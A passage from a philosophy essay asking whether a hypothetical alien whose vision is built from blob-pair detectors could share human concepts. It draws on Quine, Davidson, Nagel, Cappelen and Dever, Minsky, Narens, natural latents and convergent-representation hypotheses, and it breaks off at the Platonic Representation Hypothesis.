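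Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it, which is a reason to doubt that such a creature is possible. In the brain, the processes that keep cells alive are closely linked to those that carry information, so a replacement part would have to reproduce many effects besides electrical signals. Blob pairs are a different method rather than a different material, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too. An early code that had to reproduce every human error, illusion and delay might need oriented cells or something very like them. Putnam himself mentions that octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

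However, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter there. Cao cites some artificial neural networks as relatively successful examples. Telling cats from foxes in photographs is this kind of ability, so the alien could share it with us even if nothing that starts from blob pairs could reproduce human vision as a whole.

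David Lewis offered a way to keep the identity theory while accepting that creatures differ physically. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 3 one week and 61 the next without contradiction, because each claim is about a particular week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions temperature as a precedent, since it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma. On this view, seeing a cat would be an edge-based state in humans and a pair-based state in aliens, with both states playing the same role.

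### Crowded letters as a real case

An imagined alien could at most show that a mental state is multiply realisable. We need real cases to show that it has actually been realised in several ways. Figdor (2010) argues in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that neuroscientists already have a suitable concept in degeneracy, the ability of different structures to perform the same function. For example, a person might still recognise objects after brain damage because other areas have taken over part of the work.

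Strappini, Martelli and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, looked for a case within our own species. They used visual crowding, which makes an object hard to identify when others are close to it. In the corner of the eye, a letter that is easy to read alone looks jumbled when it sits between two others. Moving the neighbours away makes it recognisable again, and the centre-to-centre distance needed is called the critical spacing. This distance increases in proportion to the letter's distance from the point of gaze and doesn't depend on the letter's size.

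At the centre of gaze, the normal critical spacing is about 0.07 degrees of visual angle. Strappini and colleagues compiled results from eleven people who needed wider spacing. Two had had a stroke, and two had posterior cortical atrophy, a gradual loss of tissue at the back of the brain. Six had amblyopia, in which the brain favours one eye over the other, and one man had regained his sight after 51 years of blindness. For comparison, three students with normal vision identified letters 4 degrees from the centre of gaze.

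| People tested | Position of the letters | Critical spacing (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Centre | 0.175 on average |
| Posterior cortical atrophy | Centre | 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Amblyopia | Centre | 1.21 on average |
| Restored sight | Centre | 2.5 |
| Normal vision | 4 degrees away | 1.28 on average |

Strappini and colleagues conclude that all these people have the same psychological property and that different neural structures realise it. The property is the ability to recognise an object among others once the spacing is larger than the normal central value. They consider the students especially important because the centre and the edge of the visual field project to different parts of the cortex.

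The results do not establish this. The largest spacing in the table is about fourteen times the smallest, so the cases have little in common except that they all exceed 0.07 degrees. Grouping them together pairs a coarse description of an ability with a detailed description of brains, which is the mismatch that Bechtel and Mundale criticised. Strappini and colleagues think their property avoids the problem because it is simple and depends on a physical measurement. But the tests differed, with thresholds set at 50 per cent accuracy in one and 82 per cent in another. The studies of amblyopia and restored sight did not examine the participants' brains, and all the patients may have been using what remained of the same network. Strappini and colleagues call their evidence far from conclusive.

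The comparison with the students is also weak because two areas of cortex may do the same job in the same way. Polger and Shapiro would not count that as multiple realisation, since they require the realisers to differ in ways that affect how they do the job. Strappini and colleagues hold that the computation behind crowding is the same across the visual field. In Marr's terms, they may have found one algorithm running on several pieces of hardware, whereas the alien would use a different algorithm for the same task.

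### Inputs, outputs and the wiring between them

Functionalists could disagree about the mind of an alien whose behaviour matched ours to the millisecond. Pelczar distinguishes two versions of functionalism in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Input-output functionalism holds that brains with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. A brain's input-output properties concern the neurons that receive signals from the sense organs, the neurons that send signals to the muscles, and how activity in the second group depends on activity in the first. Mainstream functionalism, the more common view, holds that the wiring in between also matters, down to the processing in individual neurons.

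The two views differ on Blockhead, a thought experiment that Block devised. In Pelczar's version, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. One column lists possible states of the sense organs, a second gives a movement for each, and a third gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next. The entries make the body behave exactly as it would have with its original brain. Mainstream functionalists think Blockhead has no mind, while input-output functionalists think it has the same thoughts as the original person.

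Pelczar defends input-output functionalism about thought, partly on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection favoured brains mainly for what they made bodies do, and a brain's wiring affects the body only through the brain's outputs. If natural selection also favoured brains mainly for their cognitive properties, those must be input-output properties. As Pelczar acknowledges, a mainstream functionalist can reply that thinking partly consists in how the brain produces behaviour. One argument for this is that Blockhead is far too inefficient to be intelligent, since building it would take more resources than the universe contains. Pelczar answers that inefficient thinking is still thinking, just as a mammal still regulates its temperature despite using more energy than a lizard does.

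The alien is a much less extreme case than Blockhead. It analyses images and learns from them, so mainstream functionalists have no special reason to deny that it has a mind. As Pelczar defines their view, similar wiring guarantees similar mental properties, so the alien's state when it sees a cat should resemble ours at least as far as its wiring does. For an input-output functionalist, the alien would have the same thoughts as us if its inputs and outputs matched ours exactly, and similar thoughts if they matched roughly. Whether the same role also guarantees the same experience is a separate question.

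The line between the alien's inputs and its wiring is not obvious. If the inputs are the signals arriving from the eye, the blob-pair detectors are part of the wiring, and an input-output functionalist can ignore them. But Pelczar also describes the sensory cortex as the brain's input surface, and the visual cortex is where Hubel and Wiesel found cells selective for orientation. If early detectors belong to the input surface, the two creatures differ in their inputs. Input-output functionalism therefore doesn't avoid the problem of grain. Pelczar notes that we can describe inputs and outputs more or less generally, and doesn't try to define how much resemblance is enough.

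### Whether any grain is privileged

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that two systems with the same internal organisation at a given grain share the properties that matter for consciousness. It offers no rule for choosing the grain, and treats that choice as an open problem for theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by how far a system's parts form a unified whole, does have a rule: the right grain is the one at which its measure of integration is highest. Even if that rule is right for consciousness, it doesn't obviously settle who shares the concept CAT.

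For concepts, letting the purpose of the explanation decide seems more promising. Polger and Shapiro discuss a later example of Putnam's, in which a square peg one inch wide will not go through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought the shapes explained this, and that a calculation from the peg's molecules would be a terrible explanation given what we use explanations for. They point out that the material matters too, because a soft peg could go through. The two answers suit different questions, since the shapes explain why a rigid peg gets stuck and the material explains why a soft one does not.

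Similarly, we can explain why the human and the alien both put the fish away by mentioning only that both saw a cat. But we may have to mention edges and blob pairs to explain why one of them overlooked a cat on a patterned rug. Polger and Shapiro warn that multiple realisation is supposed to be a fact about the world, not just about how we describe it. Our purpose, however, determines only what we compare, and whether the two creatures match in that respect is still a fact about them.

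For some purposes, we describe roles too finely for them to be a good guide to who has a concept. Humans differ in eyesight, reaction times and the mistakes they make, but we don't normally conclude that their concepts differ. The man with restored sight needed about 36 times the normal spacing to recognise a letter among others, but that is no reason to think he lacked the concept of the letter A. If we described roles finely enough to deny the alien our concept CAT because of its errors or speed, we would probably have to deny it to some humans too.

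This argument doesn't extend to the state of seeing a cat. When the man looks at closely spaced letters, he is presumably in a different visual state from someone who reads them easily, even if both know that one of the letters is an A. Likewise, the alien could share our thought that a cat is on the step but be in a different visual state.

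## The view that interpretation decides what is shared

Suppose a linguist lives among the aliens with no dictionary or interpreter, and no way to measure the distances between their brain states. Her only evidence of what they mean is what they say and do, and the circumstances in which they do it. Some philosophers think that only this kind of evidence could settle what the aliens mean. If they are right, the human and the alien share the concept CAT if a good interpretation of the alien attributes that concept to it, and no further fact could show the interpretation to be wrong.

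### Rabbits and "gavagai"

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist in this position, although the people she studied were human. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees. If she only waited for remarks, she wouldn't discover that a speaker who says "rabbit" when he sees one would also have agreed to "animal". She also has to find out which sounds mean yes and no, perhaps by repeating the speaker's remarks to him and listening to the reply.

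Eventually she may conclude that the speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where she would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine compared these situations by the light reaching the eye, since a good fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. He deliberately ignored the wiring behind the eye. He later pointed out that no two people have the same arrangement of sensory receptors, and thought this ought not to matter to a translator. By this standard, blob pairs matter only if they change the answers, as they would for the alien with pooled counts, which would give the same answer for both kinds of moth.

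Even if all the answers match, the linguist does not know what "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" at the same moments whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one she saw a minute ago, since a rabbit lasts for a minute and a brief stage does not. But first she has to translate the expression for "is the same as". If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker will say yes even if gavagais are stages. She can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting her translations of other words.

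Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he believed this about every language, so nothing could settle which object an English speaker means by "rabbit" either. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as whether speakers would call a hare a gavagai, because the linguist could correct a mistake about that by asking more questions. In Quine's view, more questions couldn't settle whether "gavagai" means rabbits or rabbit stages, since there is no fact for them to uncover.

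Linguists assume that people use short words for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepted this as a working rule but not as evidence about the speakers. He may have counted too little as evidence. Some of the experiments mentioned earlier suggest that people sometimes pick out a whole object without building it from its features. If the aliens do the same, we have a reason, independent of their answers, to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". Quine would reply that this only shows what their eyes follow, and that the word could still refer to stages of a rabbit.

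### Different senses of similarity

Different perceptual primitives make it harder for a linguist to work out when aliens would say yes to a sentence. The later choice between translating a word as "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" is no harder with aliens than with neighbours.

Suppose an alien word either applies or does not apply to each row of seven blobs, where every blob is bright or dark. There are 2⁷, or 128, possible rows, so the word could stand for any of 2¹²⁸ classes of rows. Each time an interpreter asks an alien whether the word applies to a new row, the answer halves the number of classes that remain. After a hundred answers, 28 rows are still untested, which leaves 2²⁸, or about 268 million, classes. The interpreter will guess much sooner than this, because a few of the classes seem natural to her and the rest do not.

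Quine described the same need in children. A child whose parents approve when he calls crimson things "red" has to find pink things more similar to crimson ones than blue things are. Otherwise a dozen lessons would not help him with the thirteenth object. Two humans usually extend a word in similar ways, but a human and an alien might not. If an alien with conjunction pairs applies a new word to 0110, the linguist may expect it to apply the word to 1110 next and be surprised when it chooses 0011, which is as close to 0110 in the alien's code as 1110 is. Her rule about short words for conspicuous things will also mislead her if different things are conspicuous to the alien.

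These difficulties would slow the linguist down, but she could still overcome them. Quine thought we could discover what another creature finds similar by training it to respond to one stimulus and then seeing which other stimuli produce the same response. The linguist could do this with the alien before translating anything, and then rely on its sense of similarity instead of her own.

He also thought a linguist could establish that two languages group things differently. Certain islanders were said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They had a short sentence that they would accept when either a half-brother or a pelican was present, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. An alien word that covered both carpenter moths and weaver moths would be a similar case. The linguist could find out which moths it covered by asking about enough of them, without deciding whether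 it referred to moths or to stages of moths.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

If the linguist failed to translate anything at all, she might conclude that the aliens' concepts were completely different from ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that this conclusion makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that gives form to experience. His argument can be set out in five steps:

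1. Creatures with a conceptual scheme have a language, and they share our scheme if we can translate their language into ours. A completely different scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. Something has to make this activity a language and not just noise. The usual suggestions are that it organises the world or experience, or that it fits the evidence.
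3. To organise a closet, someone has to arrange the shoes and shirts in it. Likewise, a language can organise the world or experience only by sorting particular things or events. If these are ones we can recognise, we can begin to translate.
4. If a set of sentences fitted all the evidence there could ever be, it would simply be true. A different scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
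5. We do not understand truth independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement for each sentence, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of this statement is a translation into our own language.

Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter cannot tell what a speaker means without knowing something about what he believes, and vice versa. Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than you do.

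An interpreter of a wholly unfamiliar language can only begin by assuming that its speakers are right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson thinks it is unavoidable, because disagreement is intelligible only against a background of agreement. When a difference appears, nothing forces us to attribute it to the speakers' concepts instead of their beliefs. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours. He adds that it would be equally wrong to conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because we can make sense of schemes being the same only if we can make sense of their being different.

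Charity offers a way to handle the mistakes that caused trouble for causal theories of reference. Suppose the alien applies its word for cats to a speckled cushion. It probably made a mistake if it was looking across a dim room and withdrew the word after touching the cushion. But if it keeps using the word with the cushion in its lap, the word probably covers more than cats. Knowing the alien's primitives would help the linguist decide. Davidson allows interpreters to use what they know about explicable errors, and an error that would be baffling in a human may be expected from a creature whose states for tabbies and speckled cushions are close together. A linguist who didn't know about blob pairs might conclude too quickly that the alien had a different concept.

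Davidson also considers a case in which we could translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but no one could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating, since we would be relying on our own translation of what the Saturnian told us. This is a good reason to doubt that we could ever identify such a case, but it is less clearly a reason to think that none could exist.

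### Nagel's reply

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends the possibility of concepts beyond our reach in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out his reply to Davidson, whom he takes to believe that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Nagel replies that people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old cannot grasp some things that other adults can, yet those things exist. There might be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's, and they could have concepts that we could never acquire. We can make sense of this possibility without having the particular concepts, using only general ideas such as existence and truth.

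Edward objects that Nagel does not discuss Davidson's appeal to Tarski. The comparison with nine-year-olds explains why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe, but does not show where his argument goes wrong. Edward also thinks Davidson could accept much of what Nagel wants. A child who knows the rules of chess might hear that one player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players can explain how, using words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", but the child will never be able to follow the explanation. Similarly, superior beings might know truths that our language could express but that we could not understand. Davidson could accept this because he denies only that there are truths our language could not express.

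Nagel calls the view he opposes a form of idealism. Edward disagrees in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, because he takes idealism to be the view that nothing exists independently of minds. Davidson can accept that the world existed before minds did, provided our language can now express the truths about that period.

In Nagel's example, people with a mental age of nine understand much of what other adults say, which is partly how they could come to know that they are missing something. The example is therefore good evidence against the claim that one group's language can express every truth that another's can, but it does not describe a completely untranslatable language. To reach one, we would have to imagine minds less and less like ours until we had nothing in common with them. Davidson's reply to the example of Saturnian and Plutonian would apply here too, but again it concerns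 what we could recognise.

Davidson does have a reason to move from what we could recognise to what there could be. In *Davidson's New Cogito*, Nagel interprets him as holding that our thoughts could not have the content they do unless they were largely true of what they are about. If that holds for all thinkers, any creature with concepts must be right about many things. But we might not know about those things, or be able to tell that the creature was right. Davidson's argument therefore seems better at explaining when we would be justified in attributing concepts to a creature than at proving that we could interpret every creature with concepts.

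The blob-pair alien is a much easier case than Plutonians or superior beings. It is presumably about as intelligent as we are, and it sees the same cats and puts away the same fish, so the linguist would have plenty of agreement to start from. We can also describe exactly what each of its detectors does. Different primitives alone give us no reason to expect concepts we could never acquire, though they might produce some we could define but not easily use, as with the child and the checkmate.

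### Contents unlike ours

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) take seriously the possibility that AI systems could have untranslatable content. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather reports and other data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, for which our language has no word or phrase. This system still sorts things into a category, which we might learn from examples. But a system that kept redesigning its own maps might eventually represent places without using categories at all.

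They give two reasons why Quine's and Davidson's methods might fail to translate such a system. First, we might recognise that it classifies things intelligently but have no categories that match its own. Davidson could accept this, since he allows one language to have predicates that match none in another, as long as the two share enough objects. Second, these methods assume a speaker with beliefs and desires, or something similar, and an AI system might have neither. This is a more serious problem for Davidson, but it does not affect the blob-pair alien, which believes that a cat is nearby and wants to keep its fish.

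Cappelen and Dever go further and suggest that what fixes a system's contents might also be alien. Metasemantics studies what makes words mean what they do. For example, "Aristotle" may refer to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever think that such facts depend on how a community behaves and could have been different. We do not count a perfect model of a cat as a cat, because we let the word depend on what the animals really are. The aliens might let their word for cats depend only on appearance, so that anything producing the right blob pairs would count. Creatures with our own vision could adopt the same practice, so this difference need not come from the primitives.

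Not every fact about a thing can give it a meaning. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because the rock has quartz crystals in a certain place. To explain why this is absurd, they compare meanings with recessions. A society without money or banks could have a recession if its members began to barter less, but not if they all needed haircuts. We can tell the difference because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, we can judge whether an unfamiliar fact could fix a meaning by considering what meanings do, such as explaining actions, helping us assess whether those actions are rational, and allowing one speaker to change another's beliefs.

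They use the same idea to relate alien contents to ours. Sometimes we can find a content of our own that is similar to the alien one or forms part of it. If not, we can look for one that plays a similar theoretical role. For example, some philosophers think that "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, whereas "I am in pain" states that the speaker is in pain. If so, neither is an exact translation of the other, but a listener who treats "ouch" as a report of pain will understand the speaker well enough for most purposes. An alien might have a cry that didn't describe anything but always put other aliens on their guard against cats. We could match it with "There is a cat", because both would make listeners watch for a cat.

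Cappelen and Dever leave open whether this counts as communication in the strict sense. Here too, we have to decide how finely to describe a role. The cry matches "There is a cat" if we consider only what listeners do next, but "Look out!" is a better match if we also consider whether the cry can be true or false. So mapping an alien's contents onto ours is not enough to show that we share its concepts.

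### Four ways to deal with an alien word

Suppose the linguist keeps hearing the word "velm" when the aliens examine rows of spots on seed pods. A row is a velm if no two pairs of bright blobs are the same distance apart.

| Row | Distances between bright blobs | Velm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| 1110 | 1, 1, 2 | No |
| 1100101 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 1101001 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | No |

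To most people, the last two rows probably look equally irregular. The difference is obvious to an alien with pooled pair counts, because a velm is a row in which no count is higher than 1.

To translate "velm" with a single term, the linguist needs an existing term that applies to the same rows. "Irregular" does not, because 1101001 is irregular but is not a velm, while 1001 is symmetrical and is one. Mathematicians call a set of marks with no repeated distances a Golomb ruler, so she could use that term if she knew it. Whether she can translate a word this way depends partly on which terms her language already has, and is weak evidence about which concepts she could form.

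A paraphrase is easier to find. "A row in which no two pairs of bright blobs are the same distance apart" picks out exactly the right rows, using concepts that most people have. It also stays exact in longer phrases such as "velms with five bright blobs", which avoids the problem Fodor and Lepore raised about rough translations. But it may be hard to use, because a row with *n* bright blobs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 6 pairs for four blobs and 190 for twenty. Like the child who could not follow the checkmate, the linguist might understand every word of the definition and still be unable to see that a particular row was a velm.

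To learn the concept, she would have to be able to think with it herself. With practice she might come to recognise small velms without counting, but we would learn more from what she could infer. If she covers one bright blob in a velm, the remaining row is still a velm, because removing a blob removes some distances and adds none. Someone who had the concept could work this out for rows she had never seen. She might do so even if she still recognised velms more slowly than the aliens and by a different method.

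She could also start using the word before mastering it, by deferring to the aliens. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds of deference. If she uses "velm" to mean "whatever the aliens call a velm", she has gained little more than the ability to quote them. If deferring instead gives her word the same meaning as theirs, she can think about velms themselves, as the alien with a human friend could think about weavers. Cappelen and Dever warn that we do not know whether the deference that works between humans would work with an alien language. It seems more likely to work with aliens that can correct her and explain their mistakes than with a machine that only produces outputs.

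The linguist could predict when the aliens would say "velm" without doing any of this. Eight of the eleven four-place rows with at least two bright blobs are velms. The rule "a velm has exactly two bright blobs" is wrong about only two of the eleven, 1101 and 1011. A machine trained on thousands of the aliens' answers might be right every time and light a lamp whenever it detected a velm. She could then predict the aliens' answers perfectly without knowing that they depended on distances. By Davidson's standard, she would not yet have interpreted the word, because she could say that the lamp would light but could not say in her own language what makes it true that a row is a velm.

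## Whether a shared world leads different minds to the same concepts

The linguist learned about velms only because the aliens had a word for them, but she and the aliens could pick out cats before they met. Perhaps the world leads intelligent creatures to some concepts, whatever their eyes are like. Some researchers have argued for this by appealing to limits that every mind faces, and others have looked for signs of it in artificial neural networks trained on different kinds of data.

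### Why aliens might think about things and goals

The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expects aliens to think like us in some ways because they face the same limits on space, time and materials. A creature that divides its surroundings into things can keep track of what fills the space around it, and a creature with goals can decide how to use its time. Minsky thinks the concepts THING and GOAL evolve easily, and more easily than any alternative. His general idea, which he calls sparseness, is that some simple ideas have no similar ideas that are equally simple, so minds that begin by trying simple ideas will find the same ones.

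Marvin Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They worked through the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a simple form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. A machine that counted differently would need far more rules, so a search that started with short lists would find ordinary counting many times first.

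Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. Suppose we try to leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have adjusted everything else to fit, we have the same numbers under new names.

Minsky argues that even aliens would have to divide scenes into things to learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, or about a quadrillion, so he reasons that a creature that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice. This argument applies to features of any kind, so it gives us some reason to expect the blob-pair alien to have the concept THING. It gives less reason to expect the alien to have CAT, because a creature that groups features into objects could still sort those objects in many different ways.

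Minsky describes his arguments as very weak and accepts that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can vary so much. Another difficulty is that simplicity depends on a mind's starting point. An alien with pooled counts can easily check whether a row of spots is a velm, while we have to compare every pair. Turing machines give one way to rank ideas by simplicity, but evolution on another planet might start with different parts and produce a different ranking.

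### How to show that a concept is not universal

The psychologist Louis Narens, in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, complains that many claims about what aliens must know amount to "I can't imagine how it could be otherwise". To test whether a concept is universal, he proposes looking for a system that can do the job the concept is supposed to be needed for. Proving that this system cannot define the concept would show that the concept is not universal.

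His example is arithmetic. Consider a system that describes the real numbers using only addition, multiplication, "less than", 0 and 1. It can express any particular whole number, such as 3 as 1 + 1 + 1, and prove facts about particular numbers, such as 2 × 3 = 6. But it cannot define the set of all natural numbers. If it could, its axioms would leave some of its statements undecided, and Tarski had shown that they decide every one. Aliens might therefore calculate well enough to build a radio transmitter without having the concept NATURAL NUMBER, or concepts that depend on it, such as PRIME NUMBER. This weakens Minsky's best example, because his counting machines produce one number after another, which is not the same as having a concept that covers all of them.

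The same test works for some visual concepts. An alien with pooled counts may recognise cats but cannot tell 1101 from 1011, so it cannot use the counts to define the concept of a gap nearer the right-hand end, and that concept is not necessary for recognising cats. The test doesn't rule out EDGE for an alien that records where each pair occurs, because this alien can define an edge in terms of pairs.

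Narens also suggests where we might find universal concepts. Mathematicians have built ordinary three-dimensional geometry from very different primitives. Mario Pieri used one relation, which holds between three points when they form an isosceles triangle. Tarski started from solids and needed only two ideas, being a ball and being contained in something. Balls resemble the alien's blobs, so a creature whose geometry began with blobs could still arrive at points and lines.

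To decide whether two such systems describe the same geometry, Narens uses a test that Felix Klein proposed in 1872. We find all the transformations that leave each system's primitives unchanged, such as shifting or turning the whole of space, and check whether they combine in the same way in both systems. Narens expects aliens to share concepts that we can define through these transformations. For example, a sphere is all the positions a point can reach when space turns about a fixed centre. But he warns that two systems can pass Klein's test even if we cannot define one system's concepts using the other's.

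There are also evolutionary reasons to expect shared concepts of this kind. An animal benefits from recognising an object after it has moved, or a grey surface after the light has changed. People judge a grey patch on a white wall by the ratio between the light from the patch and the light from the wall. Suppose two blobs have brightnesses 2 and 8. If the light doubles, they become 4 and 16, so their ratio is still 4 but their difference rises from 6 to 12. An alien with difference pairs would lose this constancy unless it compared the logarithms of brightness, whose difference depends only on the ratio. Narens thinks the features that stay constant may vary widely between species, but that their mathematics is of only a few types.

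### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains summaries that are useful for prediction, and that many different kinds of mind will come to use them. Temperature is the standard example. Someone who knows the temperature of a gas can predict a good deal about it without tracking each molecule.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one mind's summaries can be translated into another's. A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables may be completely different, but each agent's variable must explain the whole connection between the two parts.

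Imagine a cat standing behind a narrow post, with its head visible on one side (X₁) and its tail on the other (X₂). Its coat is either plain or mottled, and this shows on both sides. Suppose that nothing else about the head gives any information about the tail. If Alice's latent variable Λ is the type of coat, it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the type of coat, seeing the head tells her nothing more about the tail.
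- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Alice can work out the type of coat from either side alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that whatever variable Bob uses must determine Alice's. Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the two sides, so it must contain any information they share, including the type of coat.

The theorem's converse also holds, so only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob may use X₁, the entire view of the head, as his variable, because once he knows X₁, seeing it again tells him nothing more about X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, she must be able to work out her variable from the head alone. By the same reasoning, she must also be able to work it out from the tail alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's variable determines the other's.

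The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, Carol starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. She flips the coin a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch of flips usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

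Both conditions still hold if we recode each side of the scene in any reversible way. So if the human records each side in edges and the alien records it in blob pairs with their places, the type of coat is a natural latent for both. The distances between states, by contrast, changed a great deal when we moved from one code to the other. Some of the alien's pairs have a blob on each side of the post, so they belong to neither side. The alien could leave these out if the remaining pairs were enough to recover each side.

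### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that Bob has Alice's concept. If he stores the whole view of the head, he has the information about the coat, but he may never have sorted cats into plain and mottled. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain the connection. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

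There also may not be a natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part of the world fixes the value of some quantity, and the parts are unrelated once we know that value. CAT alone doesn't seem to meet the mediation condition. If we know only that the animal behind the post is a cat, a ginger head still makes a ginger tail more likely, and a large head makes a thick tail more likely. The natural latent, if there is one, might be more like *large ginger cat in evening light*. But if we can recognise a cat from either end, CAT still meets the redundancy condition, which is enough for Bob's variable to determine it.

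The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ is more restrictive, though they may disagree about other things. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the marks on a moth's left and right wings. A human can tell from either wing whether the moth is a carpenter or a weaver. An alien that counts both kinds of mark together makes no separate predictions about them. We could describe each wing only by its total count, so that both creatures made the same predictions, but this description would omit the difference between the moths, and the theorem would not apply to CARPENTER. It might apply if the moths also differed in smell and in the leaves they ate, and both creatures could observe these differences.

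### Changing the sensors

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* turns this limitation into a general objection. In its example, two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms the concept BLUE, the obvious explanation is the difference in cameras. The essay suggests that we could prevent a system from forming almost any concept by giving it different sensors.

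Goals can have the same effect. In another of the essay's examples, two systems see a six-by-six grid of pixels and can turn each pixel black or white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for black pixels in the central square and white pixels around the edge. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably represent the top half as a unit and the second the central square. The essay concludes that minds converge only if they have similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals. These conditions weaken the hypothesis until it is close to the claim that identical systems think alike.

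In a reply below the essay, a defender of the hypothesis argues that minds with different sensors can still converge, but that they must be more capable the more their sensors differ. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts for us as our abilities grew. The alien could likewise learn about weavers from an instrument. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if highly capable, general-purpose minds with different goals failed to converge. This makes it testable in principle, though a defender could explain many failures by saying the minds were not capable enough.

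Another essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes a middle position by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all had to move quickly through water. But this shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The essay suggests that concepts converge in the same way. Aliens in our universe would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they lived at a similar scale to ours, they would probably also have categories like our solids, liquids and containers. They might have to study the Earth to form concepts like CHAIR or MONEY.

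The essay uses image classifiers to show how such agreement can be superficial. A classifier and a person may both label a picture an apple, but after a change the person barely notices, the classifier labels it a toaster. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. These classifiers were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the cloud's white as snow. So the form in which a system receives an image can affect what it later classifies as a mountain, even if it has learned from similar pictures.

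This suggests that the alien could agree with us about every cat we had shown it and still disagree about unusual ones. Whether it would depends on both the information its early code preserves and the distinctions that code makes easy to learn.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Artificial networks provide some evidence about how much minds with different inputs converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world.

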